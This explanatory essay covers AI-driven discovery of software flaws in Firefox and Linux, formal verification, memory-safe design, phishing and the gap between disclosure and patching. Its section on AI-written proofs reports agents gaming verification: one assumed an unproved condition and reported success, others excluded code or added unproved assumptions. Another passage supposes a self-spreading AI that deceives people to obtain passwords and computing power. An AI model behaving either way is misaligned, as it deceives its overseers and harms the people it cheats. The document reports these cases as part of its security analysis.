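Mozilla then built its own search system and switched it to the more capable Mythos Preview. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each searching one file for flaws on its own virtual machine. To report a flaw, a copy had to write a test that triggered it, and for memory errors a standard detection program checked whether the test had worked. Mozilla's engineers saw fewer than 15 false positives in total, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline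 on Firefox* (2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the search found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, of which it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the 423, outsiders had reported 41. Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. One of the flaws that Mozilla made public was 20 years old.

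The increase from 22 to 271 reflects a better search system as well as a better model. One flaw is usually not enough to break into a user's computer, because Firefox runs each website in a confined process and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla also bases its ratings on how the program crashes, generally without building an exploit. Even so, the scan showed that hundreds of flaws remained in one of the world's most carefully defended programs after years of expert attention.

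### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system used in Android phones, cloud data centres and supercomputers. By June 2026 Mythos had reportedly found 479 flaws in it. According to WeLiveSecurity, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University and a group of undergraduates tried to match that number with older GPT models and at first found about 300. When they organised the models' work in a similar way to Mythos's, they found about 600, and when they also trained the models on the properties of known flaws, they found about 1,000. Better methods more than tripled the count without a newer generation of models, so the first result was a poor guide to how many flaws the kernel contained.

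OpenAI ran a larger search in mid-October, using the model that it later released as GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines of code.
2. Other agents examined those parts and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
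3. A further group tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724.
4. Agents then tried to turn the most promising ones into exploits. They ended up with working exploits for 948 different flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The run cost $1,213,430. An attacker needs an account on the machine to use any of the 948 flaws, so none of them lets an outsider in. The agents' reports were not fully reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of those had used a different flaw from the one assigned. But the search left out 93% of the kernel, so the total number of flaws is probably higher.

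The scan also gives a rare measure of how much its findings overlap with other people's. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, so other people had already found 360, or 38%. Ecologists use similar figures to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If 38% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about 38% of the fish in the lake. By this reasoning, everyone else had together found a bit over a third of the exploitable flaws then present in this part of the kernel.

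Spring warns against applying the method to software, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because two searches are not independent. Here that dependence probably makes the estimated share of flaws found too high. If both searches mostly find the easy flaws, their results will overlap heavily even though both have missed most of the hard ones.

### Scanning the same code again

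The best way to test whether a search was thorough is to have a better model search the same code. If Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws in Firefox, later models should have found few new ones.

In November 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Mozilla's engineer Brian Grinstead said the flaws were found after further hardening with several generations of frontier models. The new model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought (Clubic, *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*).

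The 81 flaws are a clear decline from the 180 high-severity flaws found in the April scan, but still nearly half as many. Some of the 81 may have entered the code after April, so the earlier search may not have missed all of them. GPT-6 Cyber presumably missed some flaws too.

In Linux, the number of exploits found rose from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes how the company had already applied its models to the kernel by June. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 in July, and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 in October with the same search tool. The July run cost $513,690, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*. The October run cost 2.4 times as much but produced 5.7 times as many exploits, so the cost per exploit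 fell from about $3,100 to $1,279. Under Böhme and Falk's law, one would expect the cost per exploit to rise within a single tool.

These figures measure skill at writing exploits as well as finding flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol may have found many of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited but failed to exploit them. This distinction offers a society little reassurance, since a flaw that nobody could exploit in July had become exploitable by October.

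Other tests also show large gains from one model to the next. The security company Irregular has models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any challenge in the top tier. Anthropic also reported in November that its new Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

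### Can anyone find them all?

Mozilla wrote in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all. Attackers have had the advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that automated tools could not find. If machines can cheaply find everything that human experts can, that advantage disappears. Mozilla had seen no category of flaw that people can find but Anthropic's Mythos Preview cannot. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, said the tools could cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs".

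The November scan is evidence against Holley's statement, at least for the tools of April. A model that can find every *kind* of flaw can still miss many examples of each. But the scan is not evidence against the claim that the defects are finite, and Mozilla was already more cautious by May, when it wrote that it had not yet found all the latent flaws in Firefox.

Chauvin put a number on how far the search had got. In a rough personal estimate, Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, had probably found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code that people had pointed it at. Chauvin's reasons are that nobody had ever examined most of this code for flaws, so a lot of easy finds were waiting, and that severe flaws are often simple to spot once someone reads the right lines. Chauvin describes this as a move from *sparse sampling*, in which attackers and defenders each examine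 a small part of the code, to *dense sampling*, in which they examine nearly all of it. (The words here describe the search, not how common the flaws are.)

The later scans allow a rough check of Chauvin's range. If the 180 severe flaws fixed in Firefox 150 were 70% of the total, about 77 remained, or 45 if they were 80%. GPT-6 Cyber found 81, which roughly fits the lower end of the range. The rest of the range might fit too, because counting the severe flaws that Mozilla fixed in other releases would raise the number expected to remain.

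Chauvin also concluded that no future model would find as many latent flaws as Mythos had. The prediction covered all the code combined, but it already looks wrong for the Linux kernel, where GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws, more than three times the 479 attributed to Mythos.

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) objects to the idea that we can know when a search is complete. Saxe compares searching for flaws to fishing in a murky lake, an image from the researcher Halvar Flake. If you stop catching fish, the lake may be empty, or you may need a net instead of a rod. The Arizona State students had a similar experience, as they kept changing their tools and kept finding more flaws. A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that few flaws remain, especially when several different tools find nothing. But searches of Firefox have not reached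 that point, and searches of Linux are far from it.

Some flaws also can't be found from the code alone. Saxe's example is a medical database that shows patient records to nurse practitioners. This is a flaw if the hospital allows only doctors to see them, but the code may not mention that rule. Similarly, the freezer software might let a contractor who services one store change the temperature in all of them. The manufacturer may have intended this as a convenience, but the code doesn't show whether the supermarket agreed to it, however much computing power is used to search it.

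In an October 2026 interview, Altman gave up on the idea of patching every bug and suggested that AI might find bugs "outside of the normal threat model", for example in hardware, according to the Center for AI Safety. Manufacturers can't always fix a chip with a software update, so he thinks defenders will have to change their whole approach.

Mozilla disagrees that AI will discover flaws of a kind beyond human understanding. Its engineers have seen only flaws that an elite human researcher could have found, and they argue that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. The Linux scan partly supports Altman. In a sample of 166 exploits, the agents used ten techniques that were new to OpenAI's researchers and to the outside experts they asked. But these were new ways to exploit flaws, and the flaws themselves may have been ordinary. The two positions are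 partly compatible, since Mozilla is talking about one well-staffed browser and Altman about everything that runs on a chip.

OpenAI's researchers expect that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever flaws a software project contains, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. If they are right, the number of discoveries should peak and then fall, as WeLiveSecurity also hopes. No peak was visible by October, when Microsoft's largest monthly update ever covered more than 1,400 flaws, up from 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July.

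In early November, however, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If so, the backlog of known flaws is shrinking, but that would not show how many unknown flaws remain.

### Newly written code

Even a perfect search covers only the code that exists on the day of the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, but they note that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

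Suppose programmers add 50 flaws to a program every month, and a search at the end of each month removes 90% of all the flaws in it. The number of flaws settles at about 56 just before each search and about 6 just after, however many years the searches continue. If AI lets the programmers write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, both numbers double.

The timing of the search makes a large difference. If the programmers search before each release, users only ever run the version with 6 flaws. Mozilla plans to do this by scanning every change as it enters the code, and Chauvin expects the practice to leave new software largely free of vulnerabilities.

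But AI-written code can add flaws. Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026) that programs AI produces on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people who request them do not understand security. He adds that a program made for one company is hard for outsiders to obtain and study, and may exist for only a short time. Mozilla worries that, in the longer term, AI could make code too complicated for people to understand, so that flaws increase as fast as the ability to find them.

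### What exploit prices suggest

If usable flaws are plentiful, exploits should be cheap, and some exploits are. Cybernews reports that the Linux exploits cost OpenAI $1,279 each, while hacking contests had paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for the same type. But Vlcek reports that black-market brokers pay up to $9 million for a set of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. The highest price was $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019. Vlcek's explanation is that AI has made common flaws almost worthless, because everyone finds them, and rare ones more valuable.

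The rise in prices is some evidence that the best-defended products have few usable flaws left. But prices also depend on what buyers hope to gain, and a phone attack may need several flaws that work together. Spring cites an analysis of brokers' advertised prices from 2016 to 2022, which suggested that an exploit's price depended most on what it could do. He also explains that scarcity does not end the trade, because as flaws become rarer, their price rises until someone finds it worthwhile to look for another. High prices do shut out most criminals, so the remaining buyers are presumably governments and a few rich gangs. A teenager could not afford the phone exploit, but could afford the $6 of AI use that produced exploits for real supermarket refrigerators.

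### Schneier's five unknowns

Schneier agreed with Mozilla in April that the technology favours defenders, on the condition that patches reach users quickly, as he wrote in Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. In his essay on instant software, he listed five things that nobody yet knew:

1. how well AI can find flaws in commercial software whose source code is secret;
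2. how much better AI will get at writing secure code;
3. how quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them;
4. how plentiful flaws are, how easy they are to find, whether AI will find the subtle ones, and how far attackers coordinate;
5. whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders come to depend on.

The scans of Firefox and Linux bear mainly on the fourth, and suggest there were more flaws than most defenders had assumed. The first now has a partial answer. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in tests without access to the source code. That is too few for a defender who wants to find every flaw, but an attacker needs only one. Keeping its source code secret therefore gives the freezer manufacturer some protection, though not against someone who buys a controller and copies the program off it.

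## What proof and safer design can remove

Searching a program for flaws cannot show that none remain, because no number of tests can cover every possible attack, as Saghir argues in *The verification asymmetry*. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every possible input, but only if someone has written that property down.

### How a proof works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property under stated assumptions, and having a computer check the proof. For the login page of the freezer controller, there are four steps:

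1. Engineers write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. Here, for every username and password that anyone could enter, the page may grant access only if the pair is on the list of contractors.
2. They state their assumptions, for example that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes.
3. They write a proof that the program meets the specification whenever the assumptions hold.
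4. A *proof checker*, usually a fairly small program, goes through the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow from the earlier ones.

The proof covers every possible username at once. Suppose the page compares what the visitor typed with each entry on the list in turn. The engineers prove that access is off before the first comparison, and that a comparison without a match leaves it off. So access stays off until something matches, however long the list is. The faulty page turns access on when the username is blank, so the proof would fail at that line, even if nobody had thought of trying a blank username.

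Software with a correct proof can still let an attacker in. Suppose a login page is proven to grant access only when a visitor's input matches an entry on a list. If the list contains an empty row, left over from a contractor who retired, a visitor who types nothing matches that row and gets access, as the specification allows. The seL4 project, which maintains a verified operating system core, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

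Saxe gives an example in which the assumption fails. Engineers prove that if a piece of data is safe, running it cannot reveal secrets, change protected files or gain extra privileges. A program runs data that it downloads from trusted websites. If an attacker has taken over one of those websites, the data may be unsafe, and the guarantee no longer applies even though the proof is correct. The engineers could make the program reject any download that it cannot show to be safe, but they would then need an exact definition of "safe", and the program would refuse some harmless downloads.

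### Where verified systems have failed

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may touch. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code in the language C, according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*. The proof took 22 person-years, as Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*. It rules out whole classes of common errors, and further proofs show that programs cannot change or read data without permission. On a freezer controller, such a kernel could stop an attacker who had taken over the web page from reaching the program that sets the temperature, provided the manufacturer had separated the two.

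seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the engineers take on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of low-level ARM code, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and the hardware itself. The proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out *timing channels*, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

The Spectre vulnerability, disclosed in 2018, uses such a channel. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can read them by timing later operations. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) points out that no single line of code was faulty, because the leak came from correct pieces of hardware and software working together. The error therefore lay in the hardware's design, and a proof that used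 a model of the processor without timing could not have caught it. The seL4 developers have since built a defence called time protection, but its proof was still unfinished in November 2025, when Liang worked on part of it in *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025).

CompCert is a verified *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions for the processor. A faulty compiler can put a flaw into a correct program. CompCert's developers proved that its output behaves as the source code prescribes, as long as the source does nothing that the C language leaves undefined. The proof took six person-years and is eight times as long as the compiler. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2011 study that tested compilers with randomly generated programs found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end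 but none in its verified optimisation stages. The developers of a control platform for nuclear safety now use CompCert, and *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) puts its bug rate orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers.

Some of CompCert's bugs could still produce wrong code without any warning, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes two kinds. In one, an unverified part of CompCert wrote out a rarely used instruction in the wrong order. In the other, the formal specification of the processor omitted that two instructions overwrite certain storage locations, so the proof was valid only for a processor that behaved differently from the real one.

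The most systematic evidence on where such errors occur comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, or in the libraries and runtime it relies on. In one system, a user could hide a second command inside the name of a record, after which the server returned the wrong data.
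- Two were in specifications. The researchers switched off one system's protection against carrying out the same request twice, by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool reported success when the program that searches for proofs had crashed, so it would have approved anything.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found no errors in the proved protocols, although they looked for them and comparable unverified systems have many. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs found is a poor guide to how many a commercial product would have. Where the bugs were is more informative, because an attacker's input has to come in through the network, and in two of the three systems nobody had proved the part that handles network input.

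### Proofs that AI writes

Formal verification stayed rare mainly because it needed so much expert labour. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make it mainstream, and its cost has since fallen sharply.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. According to one of their theorems, when a user types a command to print "hello world", the screen can show only those words or one of a few listed errors, however the processor's cores interleave their work and even if the power fails. The proof covers the start-up code and the low-level code that seL4's developers take on trust. It also shows that no unverified program can corrupt the kernel.

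The work took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented servers. If both researchers worked full-time, that is about seven person-months, roughly a fortieth of the labour for seL4. The comparison is loose because the two teams proved different things. The xv6 proof does not show that the system will ever respond, or that no information leaks between programs.

The agents struggled most with choosing what to prove. They wrote proofs well once they had a clear specification, but the researchers had to design the main abstractions themselves. At one point the theorem about power failures was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. No proof checker could have caught this error, because it was in the specification. An agent had noted the assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full, and they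 learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

The attempt to prove the kernel correct exposed ten bugs in it, including one that could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program. It also exposed an error in the official formal model of the processor. The error let one core restore another core's access to memory after the kernel had withdrawn that access. To check their own model of the rest of the hardware, the researchers ran 77 tests on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip. They found 35 discrepancies, including one where a disk completed requests in a different order from the model.

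AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. A change to the xv6 source code moves instructions around and breaks many proofs, and the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair them. Without these repairs, the proofs would cover only an old version of the program and would not rule out flaws that programmers added later.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used agents to produce most of a 77,700-line collection of security software, including encryption and secure messaging. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than verifying by hand, but bases this on a single comparison. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, such as writing outside a block of memory, and do not show that the software computes the right answer.

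The proofs missed several defects. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, an agent swapped two inputs to the calculation of the encryption keys. The proofs still succeeded because the specification did not state the order of the inputs. The initial exchange with another program worked, but that program could not decrypt the first encrypted message. Standard test data for the larger settings of FrodoKEM, an encryption routine, showed that it was correct only at its smallest setting. Philipp also tested for timing leaks with separate tools, because a proof about what a program computes does not cover how long it takes.

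The agents sometimes cheated. When one could not prove a condition, it told the prover to assume the condition and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded pieces of code from verification instead. An agent working on xv6 ran into a bug without recognising it, then changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption. In both projects, people had to watch for shortcuts that the tools would accept.

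An AI-written, verified program has also held up well under attack. Ten agents built and verified lean-zip, a file-compression program. In a test described on kirancodes.me, another agent attacked it with 105 million inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a memory error in the unverified runtime, the software that supports programs written in the Lean programming language, and a 156-byte file could trigger it. A similar file crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

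These programs are small compared with the software a society depends on. The xv6 project needed about 240 lines of formal text for every line of the kernel, and Linux has some 6,000 times as much code as xv6. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel with AI, and says that the software under the most vital systems remains largely unverified. But defenders do not have to verify all of it. Verifying the few thousand lines that handle logins and incoming messages would protect the code that an outsider reaches first.

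### Errors in the proof checker

In the cases so far, the proofs were sound. In July 2026, however, the proof checker Lean accepted a false proof that someone had published as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same flaw in Lean to prove that 0 = 1. A person can derive any claim from a false statement like that, including the claim that a dangerous program is safe.

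Lean's developers wrote a fix on the day they received the report. The flaw can be exploited only if a malicious program runs inside the checker, so an honest engineer is unlikely to trigger it by accident. An AI agent that tries every way of getting a proof accepted might trigger it, and Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the false proof also passed a second, independent checker, which should have caught it, by exploiting an unrelated bug in that checker.

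Some false proofs are easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that exploited a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, so anyone who read the list could have seen that the proof relied on the compiler.

### Designs that remove a class of flaw

It takes less work to use tools that make certain mistakes impossible. Suppose the freezer controller sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a username, and an attacker sends 200. A program in C may copy all 200 and overwrite whatever comes next, which could be the record of who has logged in. This is a *buffer overflow*. In a *memory-safe* language such as Java or Rust, the program rejects the extra bytes or stops. Nobody has to find the individual overflows, which is why Aitel and Geer suggest that if tools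 can remove whole classes of flaws, it may no longer matter whether flaws are sparse or dense.

Memory safety does not help with the blank username. The faulty login page could be written in Rust without any memory errors, because Rust's memory checks do not cover who should have access. Stopping the program can also do harm. If an attacker can crash the controller whenever it starts, food will thaw unless a separate thermostat takes over, so the attacker may not need to take control of it.

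Rust's protection has exceptions, because programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" when they need to manage memory directly. They, rather than the compiler, are then responsible for getting it right. These sections account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to a talk published by Lean (2026). A Google team is working on tools to prove such sections correct, so that the language would protect most of the code and proofs would cover the rest.

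Old software is harder to protect because someone has to rewrite it. Saxe describes an alternative, adding memory checks to the compiled program, which engineers can do without the source code. The checks rely on guesses about which steps the original programmers intended, so they can miss some attacks, though Saxe thinks AI could improve the guesses. This may be the only repair available for a controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

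The verified version of xv6 can also run an untrusted program in a *sandbox*, where it cannot alter the kernel and can change only files that it was given access to. But the program can still write to the screen, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that it could display a fake command prompt until the next restart. A user who typed a password there would give it to the attacker without any failure in the kernel.

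### Breaches without a software flaw

Suppose the login page has no flaws, the list of contractors is correct and the hardware leaks nothing. An attacker sends a contractor a convincing email with a link to a copy of the page, and the contractor enters their username and password. The attacker then logs in on the genuine page, which grants access because the pair is on the list. The proof still holds, because the specification covers usernames and passwords but not who types them.

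The attacker could also call the contractor and pose as the manufacturer's support desk. Schneier notes that AI-generated imitations of voices and faces have already made such deception easier. A gang could instead bribe the contractor to hand over the password or raise the temperature. Requiring a physical security key as well as a password would protect against the copied page, but not against bribery, because the contractor also has the key.

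Other breaches use a feature as its designers built it, for a purpose they did not foresee. The controller might let contractors schedule a defrost for routine maintenance. Someone with a valid login could schedule one for every freezer in a store on the same night. Whether this counts as exploiting a flaw depends on what the owner meant to forbid. If the owner never considered the possibility, the engineers had no rule to put in the specification.

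Saxe argues that an AI system spreading on its own could do serious damage without exploiting any software bugs. It would persuade people to give it passwords and credit card details, use them to obtain more computing power, copy itself and repeat the process. Its spread would depend on how many people it could deceive, how quickly card companies and cloud providers blocked it, and how much computing power it could get. Schneier imagines defensive AI agents that watch users' behaviour for signs of such attacks, but he lists whether attackers could manipulate those agents as one of five unknowns.

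So without exploitable bugs there would still be breaches, but many of them would affect fewer systems. Suppose 250 contractors each look after 20 supermarkets. Anyone who knows about the blank username can get into the controllers at all 5,000 stores, while a contractor's stolen password gives access to only 20. If one attempt in 20 at deceiving a contractor succeeds, an attacker needs about 5,000 attempts to reach every store. AI can easily write 5,000 emails, but the contractors would have many chances to raise the alarm. If one employee of the manufacturer can send commands to every controller, however, the attacker needs to deceive or bribe only that person, and a proof that the software obeys authorised commands would offer no protection.

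## The time between discovery and repair

Most software comes without a proof, so its owners rely on patches, which can take months to reach them. Suppose the blank-username mistake in the freezer controllers goes through the usual stages:

1. On 1 March a researcher finds the mistake.
2. On 3 March the researcher reports it privately to the manufacturer.
3. On 17 March an engineer, who has been working through a pile of other reports, tries the trick and confirms that it works.
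4. By 20 April the programmers have fixed the login page and tested that real contractors can still get in.
5. On 1 May the manufacturer publishes the patch.
6. The first store installs it that evening, and the last one in November.

The last store is exposed for eight months. It can do nothing about the first two months, because no patch exists and nobody has told it about the flaw. The other six months are due to its own delay in installing the patch.

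Until the patch is out, the people involved normally keep the flaw secret under an *embargo*. Researchers also set a deadline, because a manufacturer without one may never fix the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, gave manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met that deadline, users had another 30 days to install the patch before Google published the details (Willis, 2025).

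### What attackers learn from a patch

An embargo cannot hide the patch itself, because anyone can download the old and new versions of the login page and compare them. If the only difference is a line that rejects an empty username, an attacker knows to try an empty username on systems that haven't been patched. The comparison is harder when the manufacturer releases only machine code, but AI can now do much of it. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

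How much this matters depends on how many machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready. Suppose 100,000 servers on the internet have a flaw, and their owners patch half of the remaining ones every ten days. After *t* days, 100,000 × 2^(−*t*/10) servers are still unpatched. The table compares this case with two variations.

| Time since the patch | Half patched every ten days | Half patched every day | Half every ten days, but 10% never patched |
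|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98,851 (99%) | 89,090 (89%) | 98,966 (99%) |
| 10 days | 50,000 (50%) | 98 (0.1%) | 55,000 (55%) |
| 30 days | 12,500 (12.5%) | fewer than 1 | 21,250 (21%) |

An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit finds 12,500 open servers, while one who needs four hours finds almost eight times as many. Patching ten times faster hardly helps against the four-hour attacker, because 89% of the servers are still open after four hours. Halving that attacker's targets would require half of the owners to install the patch within four hours, which in practice means automatic updates. Faster patching helps much more against slower attackers, but it doesn't protect servers that are never patched.

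### Reports arrive faster than repairs

Figures from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its Mythos models, cover the stages before a patch comes out. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source programs to their *maintainers*, who look after the code, often as volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's first count in May. The latest count is from Anthropic (2026).

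| Date of count | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Not patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had a patch doubled, but the number of reported flaws without one tripled. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by November, leaving more than a quarter of all reports unanswered.

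Some of the reports require no repair because they do not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The share of real flaws that have been patched is therefore probably above 12%. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it.

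VulnCheck, a critic, gives a far lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.6% of the possible flaws the models had flagged. However, most of these are still waiting for a human check, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic also withholds a flaw's details from the ledger until its disclosure period ends, which may be why the ledger lists fewer fixes than the dashboard. The ledger's slow growth is harder to explain. It listed 202 fixes in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and gained only 15 in two months, while the models flagged almost 12,000 more possible flaws.

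In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Yet maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Both figures can be true if the average covers only finished repairs, which would leave out the slowest ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

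Other people can find a flaw while it waits for repair. VulnCheck reports that the security company Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. VulnCheck also treats the rise in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from two to over 1,600 between September and November, as evidence of rediscovery. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the count does not measure how often outsiders find the same flaws.

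Anthropic expects rediscovery to become common, so it is shortening its disclosure deadlines. Maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A shorter deadline leaves less time for a criminal to find the flaw independently, but if maintainers miss the deadline, attackers may get the details before anyone has a patch.

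### PHP, from first signs to patch

Websites all over the world went offline in October 2026 because of two flaws in PHP, which about 71% of websites use. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), the first signs appeared in 2024, when a developer working for the project noticed that PHP could leave half-prepared data behind if it ran out of memory. Nobody knew how to attack this, so the project dealt with clearer problems first. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to add-ons, and the developers could not agree on which to use. The project has since called the delay an organisational failure.

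On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to run commands on a web server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The affected code dated back to 2012, yet three teams reported ways to attack it within two weeks. All three reported their findings to the project, but a criminal with similar tools could have found the problem too.

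The project made the repair its top priority. It gave the finished patch to *distributors*, the companies and projects that package PHP for users, under an embargo that was to end at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The plan fell apart two days early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) combines the PHP Foundation's account with the company's own records of internet traffic (all times are UTC):

- **20 October, about 15:00.** The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media, without technical details.
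- **19:30.** The PHP project brings the release forward by a day.
- **About 20:00.** Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working. The company deletes it, but copies circulate.
- **21 October, 03:59.** Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws.
- **07:41.** Chainguard, one of the distributors, releases software that contains the patch, more than six hours before the agreed time.
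- **14:00.** The PHP project releases the patch to everyone.

None of the leaks required a malicious insider. A consultant who posted the reference numbers had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, defended the early release, saying he had decided on it after talking to other researchers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the patch while most users could not yet install it, as Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports.

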